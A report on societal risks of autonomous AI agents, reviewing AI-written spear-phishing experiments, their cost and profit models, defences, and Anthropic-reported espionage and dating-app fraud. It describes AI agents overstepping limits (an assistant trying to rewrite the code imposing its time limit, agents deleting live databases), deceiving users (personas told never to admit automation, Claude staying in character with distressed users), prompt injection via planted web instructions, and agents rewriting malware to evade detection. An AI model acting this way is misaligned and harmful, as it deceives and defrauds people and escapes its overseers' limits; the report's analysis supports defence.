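# Societal risks of autonomous AI agents: phishing, misinformation, lost jobs and gaps in governance

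## What an AI agent is and which social harms its builders expect

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code editor, with only loose human supervision. Most current agents contain a large language model, as chatbots do. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on the text it produces, for example by sending an email it has drafted. This ability raises concerns that people will use agents to deceive others on a large scale, that agents will take over paid work, and that existing rules fit neither development very well.

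The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to offer one in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, and instead applied four working tests. A system counted as an agent if it could do most of a task without constant input from its user, pursue a broad objective through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its surroundings rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. A standing order at a bank fails these tests because it repeats one fixed instruction. The researchers add that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply nothing about intentions, which is a sensible way to read such words throughout the literature on agents.

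### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It has no access to an email inbox and keeps no record from one call to the next. The software around the model, called the scaffold or, by many engineers now, the harness, provides the access and keeps the record. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the basic cycle, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result, and repeats.

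Suppose a café owner asks an agent to find a supplier of paper cups and request a price for 5,000 of them. The scaffold sends the model a block of text with the owner's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools and their descriptions. The model returns a short piece of structured text that amounts to "search the web for paper cup wholesalers nearby". The search happens only when the scaffold reads that output and runs it. The scaffold then adds the results to the earlier text and calls the model again. This time the model requests to open one of the pages. The page gives a minimum order of 10,000 cups, so the model requests a different page. After a few rounds, the text includes the name and address of a suitable firm, and the model writes a message and requests to send it by email. The scaffold sends it. In the test agent that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents, the loop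 ends when the model delivers an answer instead of calling another tool.

Nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance. The owner never mentioned minimum orders, and a different search result would have led to different steps. Agents are useful largely because they choose their steps as they go, which is also the main reason they are hard to check beforehand.

The scaffold matters to the outcome about as much as the model does. In Gertler and colleagues' example, a research agent may search and read automatically but needs its user's approval to sign in, upload a file or submit a form. A setting of that kind determines whether a mistaken email leaves the café. Scaffolds also change how capable an agent is. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. Those scores represent one task and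 six tasks, so the ratio deserves little weight, but an older comparison also found a large difference. GPT-4's score on a set of software repairs rose from 2.7% to 28.3% when researchers changed its scaffold.

In 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ran a real trial similar to the invented café. The news site Futurism described the month-long trial, Project Vend, in which a Claude model managed a vending machine at the company's headquarters with instructions to make a profit. The model could research products with a web search tool and email "vendors", who were in fact employees of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment.

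### OpenHands-Versa and its list of harms

Until about 2025, the strongest published agents were specialists, and none could both run code and browse the web. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, asked how few general tools an agent would need for many kinds of work. Their agent, OpenHands-Versa, has four: a way to write and run code, a web browser, web search, and a reader for files such as PDFs and spreadsheets.

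They built it by making modest additions to OpenHands, an existing programming agent. The browser now gave the model a screenshot with every button and link labeled, where before it had only text. Search went through a service meant for programs, because CAPTCHAs had kept stopping the agent. A converter turned various file types into a common text format. Every ten steps, the scaffold used a fixed prompt to have the model summarize its progress and write a plan.

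With the model Claude Sonnet 4, this agent answered 51% of the questions in GAIA, a test of general research tasks, and fixed 34% of the problems in SWE-Bench Multimodal, which come from software for building web pages. It also completed about a third of the tasks in a simulated company. It scored higher on all three tests than any earlier system with public code, though by only 1.3 points on GAIA, where closed systems had scored as high as 77%.

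Soni and colleagues used the same agent for all three kinds of task without tuning it for any of them, which matters more for the question of social harm than its scores do. On research questions, 40% of its tool calls went to the search engine. On office tasks it mostly used the browser, and on programming tasks the command line and the file editor. They also recorded many failures. The agent sometimes relied on a search summary that was wrong, got stuck in a loop looking for a file, or stopped early because its own incomplete tests had passed.

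An appendix on broader impact lists the risks its builders expected as agents improve. People may misuse agents, for example to send phishing emails (deceptive messages meant to get a click, a password or money), post harmful content on social media or spread misinformation. Agents may cause large-scale unemployment as they become able to do tasks that people do now. Policymakers will also struggle to keep up with new risks and capabilities. The statement is a few lines long and does not estimate how likely or how large these harms are, so it is better evidence of what worried the builders than of whether they were right.

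In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, also raised phishing scams and the question of who answers for an agent's mistakes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years. The experts rated false information among the five most severe. Inequality and unemployment was one of five risks to which they gave a more than 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical countermeasures. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a labour-market shock is surely more likely to cross the financial threshold. The ratings cover AI in general rather than agents specifically, and Saeri and colleagues present them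 as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

The same four tools lead to all three worries because the abilities that make an agent useful can also cause harm. In the café's errand, the agent finds the right firm, reads what the firm publishes about itself and writes a message that suits its reader. A fraudster needs the same abilities as an honest buyer. A filter may catch an openly criminal request, but a deceptive email resembles ordinary correspondence, and the email tool sends both.

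The errand is also part of somebody's job. Office workers spend much of the day searching, reading, filling in forms and writing to people, and general-purpose tools can do parts of many occupations. This alone does not show whether employers will need fewer people, which has to be checked in employment records.

This generality also makes agents harder to regulate. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, observes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, while a browser can download a necessary file or malware. A regulator can write a rule for the transfer tool fairly easily, but a rule for the browser has to account for what the agent is doing at the time, and outsiders often lack the information to judge that. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they studied, and most of the products do not by default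 disclose that they are AI to the people they interact with.

### What agents can do in 2026, and what they can act on

OpenHands-Versa ran on models that are now well out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, released two and a half months later. The twelve-hour estimate had an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to distinguish between the strongest models.

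METR's November update, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but work that calls for judgment lagged behind coding. For example, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. The same month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Finding a cup supplier is a small task compared with these, but time horizons are based on software work and may apply only loosely to purchasing or fraud.

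An agent's abilities also depend on the tools its owner has connected it to. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads. Most of the rise came from general tools for operating a browser or a whole computer, so the growth has been largely in actions on the open web rather than through narrow, purpose-built connections.

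Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads of the packages that bundle them. Payments account for a small share, but the number of packages that can make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The 65% figure is based on downloads, which record that someone installed a package, not that an agent used it. Stein counts one installation as one use of every tool in the package. The figure therefore indicates what developers are equipping agents to do. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages had download figures, and companies' private tools are missing. A language model classified the tools, and human checkers agreed with it on 81% of those they labelled. Action tools make up only 36% of the available tools, which suggests that the shift has more to do with what people choose than with what is on offer.

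### Three routes to harm

Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots mostly cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, while an agent can cause harm directly. Stein separates three kinds of risk: misuse, where a person uses an agent for a bad purpose; mistakes and misalignment, where an agent does damage that nobody asked for; and structural risks, where many lawful uses together harm society.

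Misuse involves someone who intends harm. The café owner, for example, could have the agent write to firms under a false name. An outsider can also misuse someone else's agent by planting instructions in a web page that the agent will read. Stein reports that criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Those attacks only work if the agent has a tool to act with, which is one reason the growth in action tools matters.

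AI agents can cause unintended harm while carrying out a well-meant instruction. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it outside the firm. In more serious real cases, agents in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Some of these failures are plain errors. Others seem to come from taking a goal too literally, as when an AI research assistant facing a time limit tried to rewrite the code that imposed it. Developers need to tell the two apart, because better instructions might prevent plain errors but do little about goals taken too literally.

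Cumulative harm is the hardest to see in any single case, because each agent does what its user lawfully wants. One café that saves an hour by using an agent to place orders causes no social problem, but if most businesses do the same, there may be fewer jobs for the people who used to place them, and suppliers may receive more machine-written enquiries than they can handle. Stein's examples include agents flooding government websites built for human visitors, and automated withdrawals that set off a bank run. The paper calls such structural risks "mostly theoretical", yet its discussion later says that changes are already visible in the job market for entry-level software developers. Those statements are hard to reconcile unless the first leaves out employment.

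Phishing results mainly from misuse, and job loss mainly from the cumulative route. Misinformation can result from any of the routes. Someone can tell an agent to produce it, an agent can repeat a false search summary, or thousands of agents editing web pages can gradually make what people read more alike.

These routes to harm also raise different legal problems. When someone misuses an agent, that person is to blame, though investigators may not find them. When an agent makes a mistake, someone has to decide which of several innocent parties should pay. Gabriel and colleagues cite an early ruling from February 2024, in which a tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had wrongly offered a customer, though the chatbot was not an agent in the current sense. When lawful uses add up to mass unemployment, there is no wrongdoer for a court to hold liable, so any remedy would have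 to come from legislation or public spending.

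## Two experiments that sent AI-written spear phishing to real people

An ordinary phishing campaign sends one message to thousands of people, most of whom ignore it. A spear phisher first learns something about the recipient, such as an employer, a current project or a colleague's name, and builds the message around it. That research used to take a person's time, so attackers kept it for targets worth the effort. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, cites an estimate by Barracuda Networks, a security company, that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If software can do the research for a few cents, attackers have much less reason to be selective.

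Two teams have tested AI-written spear phishing by sending emails to real inboxes and counting who clicked the link. In both experiments the link led to a harmless page that explained the study. One team found that AI did as well as human experts, and the other found that it did much worse. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team asked its human experts to do.

### 101 volunteers and four kinds of email

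Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their university and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them about the phishing and the click counting only afterwards. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published a fuller account of the experiment, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, in a journal in February 2026.

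The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups. The control group received an ordinary phishing email, adapted from real spam, about a research workshop with a fee. The expert group received an email that the researchers wrote themselves, following published advice on persuasion. In the automated group, an AI agent searched the web for information about each volunteer, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent an email without human input. The agent ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of 2024. Most models refused openly criminal requests, but none refused to research a target. The last group received emails from the same agent after a person had checked them and corrected some.

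The click rates were 12% for the control email, 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the automated emails and 56% for the automated emails with human help. The more exact percentages in the journal version fit groups of 26, 24, 26 and 25 people, with 3, 13, 14 and 14 clicks. So the two AI groups had the same number of clicks, and the rate with human help is 2 points higher only because that group had one person fewer. Elsewhere the researchers give the sizes of these two groups the other way round, which would make the rate with human help the lower one.

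With groups of about 25 people, each click rate has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Fourteen clicks from 26 people, for example, are compatible with a true rate between 35% and 71%. The AI emails still clearly beat the control email, whose range goes no higher than 29%. It is much less certain that they match an expert's emails, because the margin of error on the difference between those two groups is about 28 points either way, so a large advantage for either could easily have gone undetected.

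The agent produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases, found the right person but little information in 8%, and profiled the wrong person in 4%. The volunteers had stated their university and field, which helped it identify even people with common names. Among those who later explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said the personal details had increased their trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The people checking the agent's work changed the text of 48% of the emails, and three quarters of those changes were small, such as a word or two.

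Only 60 of the 101 volunteers were active after signing up, meaning they claimed the gift card within a week or clicked. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true click rates may be higher, since some people may never have checked their email. That is reasonable, but counting only the active volunteers would not give a corrected rate, because everyone who clicked was counted as active.

### An experiment on 7,700 university employees

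Czybik and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) worked with TU Braunschweig, a German university, to make their experiment part of its compulsory phishing training. They collected 7,741 staff email addresses, the only information their software started with. It searched the web for each address, summarised what it found and wrote an email. The software used small models of at most 14 billion parameters, with open weights that anyone can download and run. The team chose them for privacy and because a cautious attacker would avoid a commercial provider.

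The search found public information on 4,010 people. Of these, 3,310 received an email that the AI had personalised, and 100 received one that a senior security researcher had written for them individually. The remaining 600 served as a comparison and received one of two generic emails, as did everyone without public information. One generic email was a password-reset message modelled on the university's earlier training. GPT-4o wrote the other, an invitation to a staff survey.

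The published click rates are 3.9% for the generic emails, 10.0% for the AI-personalised ones and 24.2% for those personalised by hand. The first and last are shares of emails delivered, but the 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of those delivered, it is 10.4%.

The claim that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate has a bigger problem. Most of the generic emails went to people with no public information about them, who clicked on generic emails less often than people with public information did. A fair comparison uses only the people with public information. In that group, 330 of 3,177 clicked on a personalised email and 32 of 547 on a generic one, a ratio of about 1.8, with a margin of error from about 1.25 to 2.5. The effect is real, but "nearly doubles" would describe it better.

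| Recipients | Email | Clicks | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University volunteers | Ordinary phishing | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| University volunteers | One email by experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| University volunteers | AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| University volunteers | AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| University staff | Generic, everyone | 144 of 3,653 | 3.9% | 3.4–4.6% |
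| University staff | Generic, people with public information | 32 of 547 | 5.9% | 4.2–8.1% |
| University staff | AI-personalised | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| University staff | Personalised by hand | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |

Oddly, personalisation helped least with the people the software had gathered the most information about. When it had written a short or medium-length profile, 12–13% of recipients clicked, about twice the rate for generic emails. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked, compared with 5.5% of similar people who got generic emails.

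Czybik and colleagues attribute this result to the writing. Given more material, the models paraphrased more and drifted from the facts, which left fewer details that a recipient would recognise. This may well be right, although some of the differences they measured in the text are tiny. Alternatively, people with a large public presence, such as established professors, may have learned to ignore unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations because they already receive so many. The results for the generic emails don't rule this out, because neither email was an invitation of this kind.

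### Why AI matched the experts in one study and not the other

The two experiments used very different human baselines. Heiding and colleagues compared an agent's emails, which referred to each person's own work, with a single good email that human experts wrote for the whole group about openings for research assistants on interdisciplinary projects. At TU Braunschweig, the human author spent five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing, with the same sort of information that the software had, and got more than twice the AI's click rate. The results suggest that AI in 2024 could equal a well-judged mass email, at least with students and researchers, but they give little reason to think that it could equal a person who tailored each message.

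An accident also affected Heiding and colleagues' baseline. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended words to the end of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference could be chance, as Heiding and colleagues point out, but a group this small is an unreliable standard for "expert" performance.

Heiding and colleagues also describe rapid progress since 2023, when AI emails still needed human help to compete with human-written ones. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary of an earlier study led by Heiding, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, and the best human-written emails reached up to 79%. In the 2024 experiment, the click rate was about 10 percentage points higher for AI emails and 25 points lower for human-written ones. The studies used different participants and emails, so neither change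 is strong evidence by itself, but the AI seems to have caught up partly because the human-written emails did worse.

The models and the starting information presumably matter too. Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, and it produced better profiles than their local models. Heiding and colleagues used stronger models and already knew each person's university and field.

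Recruitment probably explains why all the rates were so much higher among the volunteers, more than it explains the ranking. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails, whereas the university employees had received a warning about phishing a week before the first message, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. Even the crude control email had a rate of 12% among the volunteers, compared with about 4% for generic phishing among the employees. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

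Czybik and colleagues treat their hand-written emails as an upper bound on what better models might achieve. That bound seems too low. People can write better emails than one researcher can in seven minutes, and there is no obvious reason why models couldn't do so too.

In a more recent trial, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, and the click rate per email was 4.5%. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial included no human-written emails, so it shows that some older people will click on AI-written phishing, but not whether AI makes phishing more effective.

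Other researchers have avoided sending phishing emails to people's real inboxes. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had participants rate emails meant for other people, because testing them on the targets would raise serious ethical concerns. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail about their jobs, and told them what the emails were. Each added level raised the odds of saying "I would open the link" by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. A stated intention in a survey is weaker evidence than a click. The workers' explanations are more useful, since they show that wrong or vague details made people suspicious. An email with many personal details, some of them wrong, may therefore work no better than one with only a few.

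### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a personalised email at about 3 cents in their abstract, but their introduction gives a budget of $150 for the 3,310 intended recipients, or about 4.5 cents each. The full text itemises only the lower figure, with $20 spent on web searches and an estimated $100 or so for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor, which together covered all 4,010 people with public information. The 3,310 emails brought 330 clicks, so each click cost about 30 cents at the lower figure, or 45 cents if the $150 budget is right. Neither figure includes building the software or running the mail server.

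Similar people clicked on generic emails at a rate of 5.9%, so about 186 of the recipients would have clicked without personalisation. Personalisation therefore added around 144 clicks, at a cost of roughly 70 cents each.

The researcher who wrote by hand needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to get 24 clicks, or 29 minutes per click. Each click therefore cost about $17 at the average American hourly wage of $34.55, or just over $1 at a global average of $2.25. The human emails were more than twice as likely to work as the software's, but they cost more per click even at the global average wage. An attacker who needs to get into one particular account might still prefer the human, but the software would probably suit an attacker who would accept any account at a large organisation.

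Heiding and colleagues went further and estimated profits. They conclude that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large campaigns. Their model is simple:

hourly profit = (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − fixed cost) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

The payoff is $136 per successful fraud, an industry estimate. The conversion rate is the chance that a click leads to money. Nobody has good data on that for phishing, so the model uses rates from online marketing, with a median of 2.35%, a low of 0.6% and a high of 7.9%. The model assumes that an automated email takes one minute of human time and an expert's email takes 30. The wage is what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job.

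At the median conversion rate and the global wage, an automated email earns about $1.72 and costs 5 cents. At 60 emails an hour, the profit is $98 an hour. An expert's email earns almost the same amount, but the expert sends only two an hour and makes a profit of $1.20 an hour. Nearly all of the advantage of automation comes from the time assumed for each email.

That assumption is unfair to the experts. The model counts 30 minutes for every recipient, but the experts got their 54% with one email for the whole group. Half an hour spread over 24 people is 75 seconds each, which almost eliminates the gap. Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that a shared email would not work on a larger and more varied audience. That is probably right, but then the experts' 54% would not apply to that audience either.

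The figure of 50 also changes a lot with the assumptions. In the journal version's table, AI earns about 80 times as much as the expert at the median conversion rate and 36 times as much at the highest. The 2024 version used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, and its highest ratio was about 55. The ratios vary so much because the expert's profit is close to zero. At American wages the expert loses money in every scenario, so there is no ratio to calculate.

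The results from TU Braunschweig allow a rough check because they include individually written emails and the actual time these took. Putting those click rates and the seven minutes per email into the same model, with the median conversion rate and the global wage, gives an hourly profit of about $15 for AI and $4 for the human, a three- to fourfold advantage. This still relies on a guess that each automated email takes a minute of somebody's time. If it takes only a few seconds, as it could in a large campaign, AI's advantage would be much greater.

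Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120, and calculate that an attacker would have to email 9,878 people to recover that cost at the median conversion rate. At the lower click rate from TU Braunschweig, the number rises to about 66,000. Organised criminals could easily reach that many people, but an individual with a grudge against one company probably could not. Better coding agents may have made the tool much cheaper to build since then.

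### From a click to a loss

Neither experiment measured theft. A person who clicks may notice something odd on the next page and close it, or type in a password that is useless without a second login code. If the marketing rates hold, the 330 clicks at TU Braunschweig would have led to about eight successful frauds and roughly $1,000. Czybik and colleagues rightly add that the danger goes beyond money, because one compromised account can be enough to get into an organisation's network.

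*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on deception that lasts longer than one email. It studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship by text over weeks before asking for money. For a week, 22 people chatted with two partners, both supposedly human, though one was an AI agent. The participants trusted the agent more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operator. The sample was small, so those percentages amount to about ten people and four people. Still, complying with a request after a week of conversation is closer to real fraud than clicking a link is.

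The models in these experiments (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and small open-weight models of that period) are also several generations behind those of late 2026. Newer models could plausibly avoid the drifting and muddled profiles that seem to have weakened the emails at TU Braunschweig. Both experiments therefore probably understate what an attacker could do now, although email filters have also had two years to improve.

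### Filters, training and limiting the damage

AI can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails and asked how suspicious each one was. It caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and raised no false alarms. The ten it missed were all conventional phishing, so it caught every AI-written email. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that had gone to the volunteers.

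The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that Claude rarely flags legitimate email, because only 18 of the emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate email, too many for office use, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 18. Most of the phishing emails also came from the researchers' own tool, which wrote 250 of them to invented people from the same template, so they may have been similar. Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, but a phishing email sent from a colleague's hijacked account would come from a genuine address.

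When Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 of their emails on the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one. For the experiment itself, they had arranged for the filter to let everything through. Heiding and Lermen doubt that any filter can solve the problem by analyzing the text, partly because attackers can test their drafts on the same models that defenders use. They would prefer cryptographic proof of who sent a message and identity checks for anyone who registers a domain name. These measures don't depend on how persuasive the text is, so they are more likely to remain effective as models improve.

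The evidence for staff training is mixed. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier field experiments, including a 2017 trial in which mindfulness training reduced people's susceptibility more than further lessons in rules did. At TU Braunschweig, training campaigns in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, while a similar email in the experiment had a rate of 4.1%. Employees may have learned to recognise the usual template, though holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. Still, 10% of the same trained and forewarned workforce clicked on the AI-personalised emails.

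Heiding and colleagues propose training that uses the same kind of profile an attacker would compile to show people which approaches are likely to fool them. In a pilot for *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), customised lessons improved quiz scores by 20–25%, more than a commercial course did. But the participants all came from an academic setting, and people look harder for phishing in a quiz than in a busy inbox. Francia and colleagues' results suggest teaching employees that correct details about their job don't prove that the sender is genuine. Employees would do better to ask whether the request is normal and has come through the usual channel.

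Both teams also recommend publishing less personal information. Heiding and colleagues would start with details that help attackers without benefiting the person they describe. This may help less than expected, because the software at TU Braunschweig did best when it had only a few facts. Removing half of a long profile could even make the resulting email more convincing. Only people with no findable information were safe from personalisation, and a university can hardly remove all public information about its staff.

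Czybik and colleagues think the most reliable protection is technical measures that limit the damage. A second login step makes a stolen password much less useful, and narrow access rights restrict what an intruder can reach from one account. These measures work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email. People at home have no IT department to set them up, but a bank can sometimes provide similar protection. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician of 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, and that his bank had declined the payment.

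## Phishing and fraud campaigns that criminals and states ran with agents

Criminals don't publish their results, so much of the public evidence about real campaigns comes from AI companies, which can see what their customers ask a model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical misuse, so they are poor evidence of how often spies and criminals use agents this way. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and its safeguards work, and outsiders can check few of the details. The cases are still good evidence of what some spies and criminals have done with agents.

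### GTG-20006, an espionage campaign

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The company says its attribution matches public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking operation.

GTG-20006 automated much more of the work than Heiding and colleagues did in their experiment. Its AI tools gathered public information for target lists, found and registered web addresses, set up email servers, sent the emails, and watched for victims who fell for them. After a break-in, the tools copied and sorted the stolen data, which came to hundreds of gigabytes. Some scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access and collected victims' cloud files with nobody involved.

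Agents did most of the work in the phishing operation, but people still decided its purpose. They stepped in mainly to revise the agents' written instructions. According to Anthropic, they also chose each target.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The group was particularly interested in drone technology. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which is a little too strong, because Anthropic's count includes some that may appear only in the group's plans or early scouting. Fewer thefts are confirmed, but the email part of the campaign alone took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office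 and a military education institute.

The main phishing technique abused the genuine sign-in process of cloud email services. This weakens the case for relying on a second login step, because a victim who signs in on the attacker's behalf completes that step too. Narrow access rights would still limit what the attacker could reach.

The group also had agents test whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware until the products no longer did. Anthropic argues that attackers who do this could, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can write new detections. Microsoft separately described the group's method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi in July 2026, which supports that part of Anthropic's account, but the description of what the AI did rests mainly on Anthropic's own records. The account includes no figures for how many emails the group sent or how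 many worked, so readers can't compare the campaign's success rate with the click rates in the experiments.

### Dating apps with mostly artificial users

The fraud case involves an app studio in China, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles users saw were AI personas. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of roughly 500 per persona and up to 94 per user.

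Matches and messages used up an allowance that users could refill by buying coins in the app, so the studio earned more the longer a conversation went on. It instructed the personas never to admit they were automated, to avoid requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages.

The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call or social media follow. They did what the AI could not do convincingly, and a user who had seen one of them on a live call had less reason to doubt the other profiles. Even these workers mostly chose from replies that another company's model had suggested.

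The personas are a borderline case under the working tests that Staufer and colleagues applied to agents, because they did little besides converse. They do show that the deception in Gressel and colleagues' small romance-baiting experiment can operate on a very large scale. However, Anthropic's figures measure the number of conversations, not the money lost or people harmed.

Claude's own safeguards worked poorly in this case. Each exchange looked like ordinary companion role-play and showed neither the charges nor the false advertising. But some users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, and in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

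### What changed after August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an earlier romance scam, in which a bot on the messaging service Telegram offered scammers several AI models, including Claude for emotionally intelligent replies. Scammers could ask the bot for a compliment but had to send it to the victim themselves, whereas in the dating apps the AI held the conversation. AI had moved from advising scammers to carrying out part of the scam. The two cases can't be used to measure growth, however, because the bot's 10,000 or more monthly users were its customers, while the 25,000 people on the dating apps were the targets.

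The change is less sharp in hacking. The 2025 report already describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations. The agent broke into networks, chose which data to take and worked out how much ransom to demand. A Chinese group in the same report used Claude more as an adviser and programmer. By September 2026, more kinds of attacker had agents doing the hacking itself. Anthropic reported that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described, for spies, criminal gangs and a lone political activist.

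Some of this apparent spread may come from how cases are selected, since a company looking for novel misuse will tend to publish the most automated examples. Anthropic also cautions that more autonomy does not mean more harm. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Agents mostly make attacks cheaper, as they did in the phishing experiments.

### Phishing among 832 banned accounts

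Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's June commentary on another Anthropic analysis, says that the use of AI to improve phishing emails fell by 8.6% and suggests that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. This seems to point the other way, but the original analysis measured something narrower than the commentary describes.

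Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to analyse. They used a summary of each account's activity to identify the techniques its user had sought help with, then matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. Phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malicious tools by 12% between the first six months and the second, while searches for user accounts inside a system rose by 8.9%.

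It isn't clear whether these figures are percentages or percentage points. If 40% of accounts had used Claude for phishing in the first half, for example, the share in the second half would be 36.6% if the fall is in percent and 31.4% if it is in percentage points. Guru and colleagues give no count of phishing cases for either half, so readers can't tell whether the fall is larger than chance would produce.

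The totals suggest that each account counts only once for each technique. If so, someone who asked for one draft email counts the same as someone who automated a campaign of thousands. Phishing could also have increased overall while its share fell, if the number of malicious accounts grew. The sample consists of people whom Anthropic banned under its rules on cyber misuse, 80% of whom used Claude Code, so it might not include an operation like the dating apps.

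Guru and colleagues interpret the changes as a modest shift by attackers from preparing attacks to working inside networks they have already entered. The share of accounts they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The results are weak evidence that phishing became a smaller part of hackers' use of Claude, and they provide very little evidence about AI phishing in general.

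### Official fraud figures

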